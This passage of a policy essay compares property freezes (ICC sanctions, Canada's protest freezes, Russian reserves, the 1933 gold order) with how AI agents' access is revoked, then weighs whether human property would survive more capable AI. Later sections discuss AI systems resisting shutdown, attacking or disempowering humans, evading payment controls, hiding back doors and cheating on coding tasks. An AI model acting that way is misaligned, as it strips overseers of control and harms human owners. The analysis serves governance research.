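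Albanese got further because her family could sue. The United Nations had told her that it couldn't authorise her to sue in person. Her daughter faced possible prosecution for dealing with her mother, and Albanese's husband couldn't use the value of the flat. The court in Washington let them argue that the sanctions violated Albanese's right to free speech, and in May 2026 it granted a preliminary injunction, which protects a person while a case continues. An American relative may therefore help a listed foreigner challenge sanctions more than an American bank account would. A week after the ruling, lawyers in another of the lawsuits cited it to their judge in *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

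The other victories didn't return anyone's property. The professors' injunction covered only their own conduct, as Just Security notes, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says the same of the Maine ruling, which left the sanctions on foreign officials in place. A listed prosecutor's bank still can't pay out his money, although the professors can now advise him without fear of prison.

The professors were defending speech and had no frozen property, so comparing them with the judges isn't a clean test of legal standing. The case of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, is a closer test. OFAC froze its assets in February 2006 while investigating whether it had funded Hamas. In 2009 a federal judge held that the freeze violated the charity's Fourth and Fifth Amendment rights. KindHearts was an American organisation and won on much the same kind of property claim that the ICC judges lost. But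 it never reopened, and under a later settlement it gave away its remaining money and closed.

In September 2020 the US government listed the ICC's previous prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues. President Biden revoked the sanctions order the next spring, and OFAC removed both of them. They were the first ICC officials to come off the list, and no court ordered their removal. The State Department expanded the current sanctions on 9 October 2026 by listing the ICC itself, which MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* called "a major escalation". Companies that provide services to the ICC may now face penalties as well.

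### Canada's freeze on protesters

In early 2022, truck drivers and others protesting Covid rules blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings. On 14 February the Canadian government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used before. An order the next day required banks to stop dealing with people who took part in the blockades. The banks didn't need a court's approval, and customers couldn't sue them for complying in good faith.

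Police gave names to the banks, and the banks identified the accounts to freeze. They froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Some were joint accounts, so people who hadn't protested also lost access to their money. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, and by then the banks had released most of the accounts or were about to.

Most of these owners were Canadians with full constitutional rights, and the ones who sued won. In January 2024 the Federal Court held that the government had lacked reasonable grounds to declare the emergency. It also held that the financial measures breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, partly because nobody had to meet an objective standard before the banks froze an account. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

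The rulings may make a future government more careful, but they came too late to help anyone who couldn't pay the rent that February. Courts are usually much better at protecting owners from permanent loss than from a week without money, and a week was long enough to disrupt a protest that depended on fuel and food.

### Russia's reserves

Even a nuclear-armed state can have its wealth frozen if somebody else keeps the records. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned transactions involving the reserves of Russia's central bank. About €210 billion of these reserves were in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels similar to DTC in New York.

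Russia's central bank has kept title to its bonds but lost years of income. As the bonds mature, Euroclear receives cash that it can't pay out, and invests it. This earned almost €7 billion in 2024. Under Euroclear's terms, the interest doesn't belong to the central bank, and since 2024 the EU has used most of the profit to support Ukraine. Albanese's blocked account, by contrast, would have earned interest for her.

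The Russian central bank's title to its frozen assets still affected what the EU was willing to do. In December 2025, EU leaders considered lending Ukraine the cash that had built up at Euroclear. Belgium objected, partly because Euroclear would still owe the central bank the money and might have to repay it at short notice after a peace deal or a lost lawsuit. The leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. The same month, the EU replaced a freeze that its members had to renew every six months with one that has no fixed end date. The central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for about 18 trillion roubles, although a Russian judgment would be hard to enforce in Belgium.

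Russia has been unable to use the money for more than four and a half years, but its title has probably stopped the money from going to someone else. An AI agent that loses its login has no similar protection. The firm can give the same access to another agent the same day, without having to consider whether the first agent has a claim to it.

### Gold in the house

People who distrust banks often prefer property they can hold, such as gold. On 5 April 1933, President Roosevelt ordered people in the United States to hand over most gold coins, bars and certificates by 1 May, in return for other money at $20.67 an ounce. Each person could keep up to $100 in gold coin, and there were exceptions for rare coins and for gold used in industry. Anyone who kept the rest risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

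The government compensated people for the gold it expropriated, but the compensation soon looked poor. In January 1934 it raised the official price to $35 an ounce. A person who had handed over 100 ounces had received $2,067, and would have had $3,500 by waiting nine months if the law had allowed it.

Roosevelt based the gold order on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress had extended to peacetime emergencies the month before. The accounts in New York were frozen under a narrower law, IEEPA. The ICC judges' *Complaint* explains that Congress passed it in 1977 largely to limit the peacetime powers that presidents had under the 1917 act.

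The government could easily reach gold in a bank vault. Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer, kept 27 bars weighing about 5,000 ounces at Chase National Bank. Chase refused to give them back, Campbell sued, and prosecutors charged him with breaking the gold rules. A judge threw out one charge because the wrong official had issued the order, but upheld the government's power to take the gold. The Treasury soon issued a corrected order.

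Gold kept at home was much harder to reach. The government relied mainly on bank records, the threat of prison and people's willingness to comply, rather than searching millions of houses. Many complied, but in January 1934 official statistics still listed about $287 million of gold coin as outstanding. Some of this had been lost, melted or taken abroad, so nobody knows how much people had deliberately kept.

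People who hid their coins kept effective control of the metal, but they couldn't openly sell it, spend it or borrow against it. Americans couldn't freely own gold bars again until the end of 1974. A house is easier to keep using than hidden gold, because the owner can go on living in it without anyone else's cooperation.

The courts were little help to people whose contracts had promised them gold. In *Perry v United States* (1935), the owner of a government bond argued that Congress couldn't cancel its promise to repay him in gold. The Supreme Court agreed but awarded him nothing extra because he couldn't have lawfully kept or sold the gold and so hadn't shown a loss.

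The same problem arises with cryptocurrency. During the Canadian protests, an Ontario court ordered Nunchuk, which makes software for storing bitcoin, to freeze some users' holdings. Nunchuk replied that it couldn't, because only the users had the keys. Police had meanwhile sent exchanges a list of digital wallets to refuse, so a protester could keep the bitcoin but would have trouble using it to buy diesel. Similarly, if an AI system had the only copy of a key, nobody could take its coins directly, but people could refuse to sell it anything.

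### How often owners lose property

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. To estimate how common such losses are, we need both the number of losses and the number of holders who could have had one. The figures below come from different countries and measure different kinds of loss, so they are useful for orders of magnitude but not for ranking.

The number of British account closures comes from data that banks gave the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator. The property-data company RealtyTrac, later renamed ATTOM, counted American homes with foreclosure filings, the legal steps by which a lender takes a home after missed payments. *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (Kobrin, 1980) counts foreign-owned firms that governments in developing countries had taken over. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, added up state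 and federal forfeitures in *Policing for Profit* (2020).

| Event | Count | Set against | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts frozen in Canada, February 2022 | 280 | 31 million adults | 1 per 110,000 |
| Accounts closed by UK banks, 2021–22 | 343,000 | 54 million adults | 1 per 160 |
| US homes with foreclosure filings, 2010 | 2.9 million | About 130 million homes | 1 in 45 |
| US homes with foreclosure filings, 2024 | 322,000 | About 140 million homes | 1 in 440 |
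| Foreign-owned firms expropriated in developing countries, 1960–76 | 1,535 | All such firms | Under 1 in 20 over 17 years |
| US forfeitures, 2018 | $3 billion | About $100 trillion of household wealth | 3 cents per $1,000 |

An ordinary owner is much more likely to lose a home to a lender than to a government acting under emergency powers. Foreclosure is the most predictable of these losses, because the owner agreed to the loan and usually gets months of warning. The bank itself is the most likely to cut off a customer's access to a bank account. A closed account is less serious than a frozen one, because the customer normally gets the balance back, but people can struggle for months to open another. Since April 2026, British banks have had to give customers with new contracts 90 days' notice and a reason before closing their accounts, with exceptions for suspected crime.

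The risk for some groups differs widely from averages such as three cents per thousand dollars. The US sanctions list has something like 20,000 entries, including companies and ships, or about one for every 400,000 people in the world. By June 2026, it included eight of the eighteen ICC judges. In the 21 states with usable data on forfeiture, half of all forfeitures of money were worth less than about $1,300, so hiring a lawyer would often cost the owner more than the property was worth.

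The rates also change quickly. British banks closed about 45,000 accounts in 2016–17 and more than seven times as many five years later. American foreclosure filings were about ten times as common in 2010 as in 2024. Expropriations of foreign firms peaked in the mid-1970s and had almost stopped a decade later. The previous ten years were a poor guide to the risk, as they were for slaveholders in 1860, though here they sometimes made it look too high.

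Counts of freezes and seizures also miss what people give up to avoid them. Before the injunction, Davis had withdrawn a publication, cancelled a podcast appearance and stopped advising the ICC's prosecutors on crimes against women. Rona had dropped plans to write articles and file briefs. Georgetown and Columbia cut their ties with Albanese. Nobody had frozen any property belonging to Davis, Rona or the two universities.

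## How an AI system's access is withdrawn in practice

An administrator can stop a firm's payment agent by removing its permission on a settings page, without an emergency order or a sanctions list. This is much easier than freezing a judge's bank account, but it can stop less than the administrator expects. Several companies keep the agent running, each controls only part of its access, and some of what the agent has started will continue after its permission ends.

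### Who can switch off what

The paying agent has two main parts. One is an AI model, which its developer usually runs on servers it owns or rents. The other is an ordinary program on computers the firm rents. The program sends details of unpaid invoices to the model, carries out the actions the model proposes, and stores the agent's logins.

| Who acts | What they can switch off | What still works |
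|---|---|---|
| The employee who set the task | That task | The agent's logins, and tasks from other employees |
| The firm's administrators | The agent's logins, spending limit and list of approved suppliers | Payments and orders that outsiders have already accepted |
| The model provider | The firm's use of the model | The logins, and payments already scheduled at the bank |
| The cloud company | The computers that run the program | The logins, which the firm can use from other computers |
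| The bank | The agent's login, or the whole account | Ordering goods through supplier portals |

If the provider cuts off the model, the agent can't make new decisions, but its bank login remains valid. The firm could connect another company's model to that login the same day. If the bank cancels the login, the agent can still read invoices and order goods, but can't pay for them from that account. To end all of the agent's access, the firm has to stop the model and cancel each login.

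A firm's administrators can stop only that firm's agents, while a model provider that withdraws a model could halt agents at thousands of firms at once.

### How a login is delegated

According to IDPro, an association for people who manage digital identities, websites that needed access to a customer's account elsewhere used to ask for the customer's password, store it, and log in as the customer. The customer could not limit what the website did with the account, and could often stop it only by changing the password.

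A standard called OAuth 2.0 largely replaced this practice. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. For the paying agent, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A manager logs in on the bank's own website, so the agent's program never sees the password.
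2. The bank displays what the program wants to do, such as paying approved suppliers up to $5,000 each, and the manager agrees.
3. The bank issues the program an *access token*, a string of characters that represents this permission for a limited time. It often issues a *refresh token* too, which the program can exchange for new access tokens.
4. The program attaches the access token to each payment request, and the bank checks it before paying.

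The manager can later cancel this one permission without changing the password or disturbing other programs that use the account.

South and colleagues propose adding two tokens for AI agents. One would identify the agent. The user would sign the other, which would record what the user has delegated to the agent and include an expiry date or an address where others can check whether the user has cancelled the delegation. They advise against relying on instructions in ordinary language to limit an agent, because a model can misread them or an attacker can trick it. A spending limit that the bank enforces still works if the model makes a mistake.

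Many people give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, calls this a common pattern and warns that it makes it hard to know who did what. Sharing a password also makes the agent's access awkward to revoke. If an employee has shared a bank password with the agent, the bank may be unable to tell the two apart, and the firm can't lock out the agent without also locking out the employee until the employee gets a new password.

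NIST has not yet finished its guidance on withdrawing an AI agent's access. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. One standard under consideration would let a firm create and remove an agent's identity across many systems from one place. The project covers agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the responses but is still taking comments and has yet to draft a full project description, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*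 (NCCoE).

### Why a cancelled permission can keep working

If the manager cancels the agent's permission at 2:10, the agent may still be able to use a service at 2:15, depending on how that service checks tokens.

Many access tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes the permission and an expiry time into the token and signs it with a cryptographic key. A service that receives the token checks the signature and the time without contacting the issuer. This check is fast and works even if a different company runs the service. But cancelling the permission doesn't change the token, so the service keeps accepting it until it expires. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft NIST guide for federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, acknowledge that immediate revocation everywhere "is not always possible" with such tokens.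 OAuth's revocation procedure mainly lets a program report that it no longer needs a token, which *OAuth 2.0 authorization using blockchain-based tokens* (2020) likens to logging out.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour. When the manager cancels the permission, the issuer stops accepting the refresh token, so the program can't get another access token. If the program renews its token every hour and the manager cancels at a random moment, the last token will work for another 30 minutes on average, and for 60 at most. A program that makes 40 payments an hour would make about 20 more in an average delay. Five-minute tokens would reduce the average delay to two and a half minutes, but the program would need 288 tokens a day instead of 24.

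A central check can remove the delay. *Capability-Based Multi-Tenant Access Management in Crowdsourced Drone Services* (2025) describes a version in which the service checks every token with the issuer, so a cancellation takes effect at the next request. This requires an extra message each time and lets the issuer see where people use their tokens. Alternatively, the service can download a list of cancelled tokens and check against that. This creates less traffic and protects privacy better, but a service that downloads the list every ten minutes could accept a cancelled token for up to ten minutes.

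The paying agent's bank issues and checks the agent's tokens, so it can easily run a central check. A supplier portal that accepts another company's tokens is more likely to rely on them expiring. Even if expiry takes an hour, that is faster than the days some banks took to stop the sanctioned judges' cards, though a program can make far more payments in an hour than a person can.

### Keys that nobody cancels

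Many programs use an API key, which is a long password for software, instead of short-lived tokens. The key often has no expiry date and works for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI systems to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or similar personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

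The best evidence on how long such keys last comes from *Keys on Doormats*, by Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026). They searched the code of about 10 million websites for keys that developers had published by accident, then tested the keys with harmless requests. They found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, including Amazon's cloud, the payment company Stripe and OpenAI. One set belonged to a bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years.

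Demir and colleagues then emailed the affected organisations and kept testing the keys.

| Time since the first emails | Exposed keys that still worked |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1,175 |
| 14 days | 865 |
| 172 days | 660 |

In the first two weeks, owners removed about half of the exposed keys from their websites but cancelled only about a quarter. After almost six months, 56% of the keys still worked. Deleting a key from a page doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it from using it. Some owners never received the emails, which reached only about 71% of the affected sites. The sample leaves out keys that careful owners had already cancelled, so a typical exposed key probably doesn't last this long.

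Copies cause the same problem for AI agents. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents. It identified 520 skills with security problems that could expose passwords or keys. After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which someone had written a key directly into the code. But other people had already copied some of the skills, and fixing the original doesn't remove the key from the copies.

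People also forget permissions that were never exposed. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) reports that 80% of participants rarely or never checked which outside apps could use their account. Some wrongly believed that deleting an app from their phone also ended its access.

Nobody seems to have measured how often firms cut off AI agents' access, so there is no good figure to compare with the rates of account freezes and foreclosures. Access that an owner could cancel in a minute often lasts for months or years because people forget about it or don't want to risk breaking something. An AI agent's access could last a long time for the same reasons.

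### Payments and orders already under way

Cancelling a login blocks the agent's next request, but not necessarily the ones it has already made. Suppose the agent schedules 40 payments for Friday and the manager cancels its login on Thursday. The bank already has the instructions, so the payments will go out unless the manager cancels them too.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why access is hard to withdraw when an agent's work spreads across several companies. An administrator can cancel the task, revoke the token and see the program close while a job from the agent is still queued on another company's computer. In a small simulated test, such a job still ran when the administrator only cancelled the task or only withdrew the permission at its source. It stopped when the service that would carry it out also blocked work under the old permission.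 Zhu and Wang recommend that a system report an uncertain result as "indeterminate" instead of assuming after a while that the shutdown worked.

If the agent orders a machine and the connection fails before the seller replies, the firm doesn't know whether the order went through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking the agent's permission prevents a second attempt but leaves the first unresolved. The firm has to ask the seller, and until it gets an answer it should treat the money as possibly spent.

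Information is even harder to recover. When a user cancels an app's access, the app's tokens stop working, but any data it has already downloaded stays on its own computers, as *Exploring Privacy Implications in OAuth Deployments* (2021) notes. Similarly, an agent's program that has copied a firm's supplier list keeps the list after its login ends.

Completed payments are also hard to reverse. Under American states' rules for wire transfers, a firm generally can't cancel a payment order after its bank has accepted it, unless the bank agrees. If the order passed the agreed security check and came through a login that the firm had given out, the firm will usually bear the loss. Once a supplier has been paid what it was owed, the money is the supplier's property and is legally protected as such. A principal who revokes an AI system's access may therefore be unable to reverse the payments the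 system has already made.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "rollbacks", technical ways to void or undo an agent's actions. Their examples are changes inside a company, such as mistaken updates to staff pay. A rollback is much harder when an outsider has already received money and doesn't want to give it back.

### Suppliers who haven't heard

A principal has the legal power to end an agent's actual authority, but outsiders may not know that it has ended. Section 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* protects them by providing that this doesn't by itself end the agent's *apparent authority*, which lasts until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal.

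Suppose a human purchasing agent has ordered paper from the same supplier every month for two years. The firm dismisses the agent on Monday without telling the supplier, and on Tuesday the agent orders another $3,000 of paper. The firm will probably have to pay for it, though it can try to recover the money from the agent. If the firm had told the supplier on Monday, the supplier couldn't have relied on the order.

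The rule doesn't apply directly to an AI system, which isn't an agent in the legal sense, but the firm is probably no better off. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A supplier that receives an order through the firm's usual account has good reason to think the firm sent it. The firm also can't recover its loss from the AI system, which has no money.

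Better identification of AI agents could help both firms and their suppliers. Chan and colleagues suggest that linking an agent to a person or company would provide evidence of whom it was contracting for. If suppliers could also check whether the firm had cancelled the agent's authority, as South and colleagues propose, a court might expect them to do so before accepting a large order. A supplier might then be able to reasonably rely on a cancelled permission for only minutes instead of weeks.

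### Banned accounts and appeals

A model provider can cut off a customer as well as a particular agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes figures on how often it does this. The January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the second half of 2025. The table adds the half-years before and after, from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the July 2026 edition.

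| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | About 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | About 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | About 11% |

The shares are approximate because Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later period than it received it. Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and appeals succeeded about three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. The figures also don't separate real customers' accounts from those opened in bulk for spam or fraud. Only about one in 28 banned accounts led to an appeal in the second half of 2025, so the number of overturned bans is a poor measure of how many were wrong.

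Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy or terms of service, or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. Its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that users can appeal through a form, and that people whose personal accounts were banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data or delete the account. Anthropic decides the appeals itself. A customer who loses an appeal could still sue for breach of contract, much as Marrone could sue the jockey club, although the terms of service may leave few grounds for a claim.

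All these remedies belong to the customer. If a ban stops the agent that makes a firm's payments, the firm can appeal, sue or move to another provider, and it keeps its money and bank account in the meantime.

### Governing agents through payments

Most of the controls described so far depend on the firm wanting to stop its agent. Governments might also want a way to stop agents whose owners can't or won't stop them. Denton suggests using the payment system in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a blog post for Bank of England staff. These are Denton's own views, not the Bank's policy.

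Denton argues that an AI system running on many computers in several countries may have no physical off-switch, but will need money to hire people or rent more computers. Payments are practical to control because they are easy to measure and a fairly small number of banks, card networks and payment companies handle most of them. Governments already require many of these companies to check customers' identities and block payments to people on sanctions lists. Denton thinks cutting off an AI system's access to payments could work as a "kill switch".

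The post lists several possible rules. Agents' digital wallets might need registration, and regulators could cap what agents spend or restrict what they buy. Payment companies could flag unusual transactions for review, manage agents' connections more tightly, and prepare to refuse service in high-risk situations. People would keep their freedom over their own money. Denton calls the approach "reversible" because governments could relax the rules if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

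Under these rules, an agent's ability to pay would by design be easier to revoke than a person's. Companies have begun to build some of what this would require. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Visa system that identifies agents to merchants and a Google system that records what a user has authorised in a signed "mandate".

The proposal works only if payment companies can tell agents from people. NIST warns that they may struggle when an agent has been given the user's own password. Denton also claims that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale. This seems too strong, because deleting an entire dataset, one of NIST's examples of the damage an agent could do, doesn't require a payment.

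Another objection is that payment controls reach only agents that need the lawful economy. Broughel raises it against a related proposal that Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson published in August 2026. Their proposal covers "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or organisation. An agent could become untethered by accident if, for example, its creator died. Cowen and Pearson suggest making such agents hold capital, so that they have something to lose if they behave badly. Since nobody can impose a duty on the agent directly, they would make computing and payment companies liable for dealing with unregistered agents. They compare an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which ports may refuse.

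Cowen and Pearson concede that an agent with a reason to avoid these companies would probably succeed, so the rule would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". Denton considers one way of avoiding them, holding cryptocurrency, which no intermediary can cancel, but expects that agents would still need regulated companies to convert it into ordinary money.

Broughel still thinks the approach could be worthwhile. Criminals get around banks' identity checks too, and governments keep the checks because they improve behaviour on the whole. That standard is reasonable for fraud, where each missed case does limited harm. It is less reassuring for an AI system that could do enormous harm, because catching most of the others wouldn't make up for missing it.

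Governments can also misuse control over payments. Broughel cites Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department ran from 2013 to 2017. Officials pressed banks to stop serving legal businesses that the government disliked, such as gun sellers and payday lenders. In response, Broughel proposes that rules for agents be public, rest on legislation, and target only conduct that nobody defends. The sanctions on the ICC judges were public and rested on a statute, but they punished conduct that many governments defend. A payment system that can cut off any agent within minutes will probably be able to do the same to a person, so its safety for human owners depends on who may order a cutoff and what they must prove first.

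## Whether human ownership would survive AI systems more capable than people

Banks, cloud companies and courts can cut off an AI agent because people run these institutions and the agent can't stop them. Human owners rely on the same institutions to protect their houses and savings. If AI systems became more capable than people at nearly everything, including running banks and winning wars, people could no longer count on running these institutions or on AI systems being unable to stop them. Some writers think such systems would have their own reasons to leave human property alone. Others think the systems would take it, or that people could keep legal title to everything they own and still lose most of their influence.

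### Retiring among stronger neighbours

In a 2009 essay that Assadi cites, the economist Robin Hanson compared humans in such a future to people choosing a foreign country to retire in. Retirees need low prices and protection from theft and violence, but they don't need the locals to value their skills or share their morals. Hanson concluded that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing laws with them. If robots settled disputes with humans under the same laws they used among themselves, even a small pension could buy a comfortable life in a very rich economy.

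The comparison describes what humans would need but not why they would get it. A foreign retiree's savings are fairly safe because the locals keep their own savings in the same banks. Assadi wants to create a similar situation by letting AI systems own property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he proposes this for later systems that pursue the same goals from one task to the next, not for today's models. These systems could refuse work, earn wages, and buy land or shares. Humans would no longer own them, but could own anything else and live on rents and dividends. Each system would leave human property alone for fear that its own would be taken next, just as other states leave Alaska alone.

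Assadi uses Russia after 1917 to show what happens when nobody's property is safe. The Bolsheviks confiscated factories, land and grain, and took steps towards abolishing money. Industrial output fell by about 80%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. A civil war caused some of this collapse. The example is also a poor match for a future in which humans are idle, because the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Taking it from people who produced nothing wouldn't reduce output in the same way.

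Filan argued that AI systems could adopt a rule that only those who do useful work may keep property, and that systems still at work would have no reason to object. Assadi replied that they would have a reason, because they would expect to become obsolete too. For example, older AI systems that work alongside newer ones and save part of their wages would eventually be as useless as the humans, with savings to protect. If they had accepted the rule, they would have helped establish that others may take those savings.

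Filan suggested that AI systems might escape obsolescence, since engineers can inspect and alter them more easily than a brain. Assadi answered that engineers might find ways to upgrade humans as well. Assadi's argument seems to require that progress keep leaving behind older systems that still want to keep their savings. If an old system could buy its successor's abilities, it would have little reason to fear a precedent for taking property from less capable owners.

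### A game of attack and trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives a more formal argument for letting AI systems own property. At present a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. A capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to resist, and people would then have a reason to strike first. The argument concerns systems of "moderate power", which could either win or lose such a conflict.

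Their model treats humans as one player and AI systems as the other. Attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side, which for humans includes switching an AI system off. The numbers are only illustrative.

| What the two sides do | If AI systems have no rights | If AI systems can own property and make contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
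| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each from every exchange, for as long as they trade |

When AI systems have no rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

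The threat of punishment wouldn't deter AI systems that already expect humans to switch them off. A right not to be deleted might help by itself, but only under certain payoffs. In one example, AI systems obey while humans exploit them, and the systems get 1,500 while humans get 3,500. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would work. AI systems would need more than 1,000 to obey, and giving them that much would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. AI systems would also have reason to doubt a promise that kept costing humans money.

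Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court could enforce a contract for one vaccine, but not a promise never to attack, since the court might not survive the breach. After 1,667 exchanges, each side's total payoff is 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring.

If the players valued later gains less, more exchanges would make up for it only up to a point, although Salib and Goldstein say that in general the players would just need more of them. Suppose each exchange has a fixed chance of being the last. The expected total is then 3 divided by that chance, so it exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, that allows about a 20% chance each year that trade will end. If humans thought the yearly chance of AI systems outgrowing them was higher than that, then in the model they would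 do better to attack while they still could.

Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side has to trust the other not to attack. If trade would bring each side 6,000 in total, a side should choose it as long as it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below one half. If trade would bring only 5,100, a 10% chance is enough to make attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting AI systems rights would help build this trust, because it would be a public sign that humans meant to trade.

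Their argument also depends on humans having something to sell. AI systems might keep hiring people even after surpassing them at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 from an hour of research, or spend that hour checking servers that a person would need a whole day to check. It gains by paying the person anything under $1,000 to check them. But the wage might not cover the person's food, especially if the land and energy that produce the food could run more AI systems. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour loses all its value, AI systems will again do best by seizing what humans have.

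Humans' main protection would then be the damage that fighting would cause. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war destroys 20% of everything, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split. If AI systems instead have a 99% chance of winning and a war destroys 1%, they can expect about 98% from fighting, so humans could bargain for at most about 2%. That might be plenty in a vastly richer economy, but it would depend on humans' ability to do damage and very little on their old deeds and accounts.

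### A city that mice own

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. They respond to arguments like Assadi's in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the book's website. They think AI systems could respect each other's property and still take ours, because the systems could agree on what belongs to each of them without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. Similarly, people who respect each other's property don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs.

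Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property. The mice also make the big decisions, by running across a board with the options written on it, and the human residents must obey. It is safe to predict that humans would end up with the power, though nobody could say when the arrangement would fail.

The example conveys the gap in ability, but mice can't notice a theft or complain to a court. A closer case is a small child who inherits a fortune. The trustees could easily outwit the child, yet most don't steal, partly because courts run by other capable adults would punish them. So owners can keep property among much more capable people. But the adults who protect the child were once children and usually care about children. Humans would need some AI systems to protect their property in the same way, and a law alone would not ensure that.

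A simpler objection is that power decides who keeps property. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had the power to take it. An AI system able to take everything people own would have little reason to manage it for them, since they would be weaker and might later replace the system. The objection also applies to powerful people. A chief executive whose AI system obeyed only him might ignore the board's legal right to dismiss him.

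One reply is that AI systems may not have such ambitions. Developers train models on written specifications that include instructions to serve users and obey the law. If this training works and keeps working as models improve, the most capable systems might behave like conscientious employees. The rich people and officials in charge would then have little reason to abolish money. An executive who wanted a model to be secretly loyal to him would struggle to get the change past safety staff, shareholders and the government.

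This makes it possible, though not necessarily likely, that property would survive. Models that cheat on programming tasks show that the training sometimes fails. A whole company could also agree to something that its chief executive couldn't do alone.

### One system or many

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if AI systems could easily move to some other arrangement. He considers three alternatives, in which a single system owns everything, only systems with superhuman skill at cooperation own property, or only AI systems own property.

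A single dominant system would have nobody to fear. Assadi thinks one might emerge through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether this happens depends on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Assadi judged, from data he called extremely noisy, that $r$ in recent AI research was about as likely as not to exceed 1. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%, because chips and outside data wouldn't grow along with the research. His case depends heavily on that low estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to say whether one system or many will emerge, and think it unwise to rely on a plan that needs many.

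If there are many such AI systems, the survival of human ownership depends largely on how well they can cooperate without humans. Even perfectly rational parties may fail to reach a deal because they hide their strengths from each other or can't commit to keeping it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to overcome these problems by inspecting each other's minds or by jointly building a third system that both trust. Humans couldn't join such deals because they couldn't tell an honest design from a deceptive one.

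Assadi is more doubtful, arguing that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and that one party could hide a back door in the jointly built system. He also points out that Amazon doesn't rob someone selling ice cream on a beach, despite being far better organised. But the comparison leaves out that Amazon and the ice cream seller are subject to the same courts, which neither controls.

AI systems would need less skill to agree on a rule that only they may own property. Assadi doubts they would choose it, since most visible divisions between groups never lead to war, and mixed groups of humans and AI systems might compete with each other instead. He warns that denying AI systems all rights would make their division from humans matter more. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

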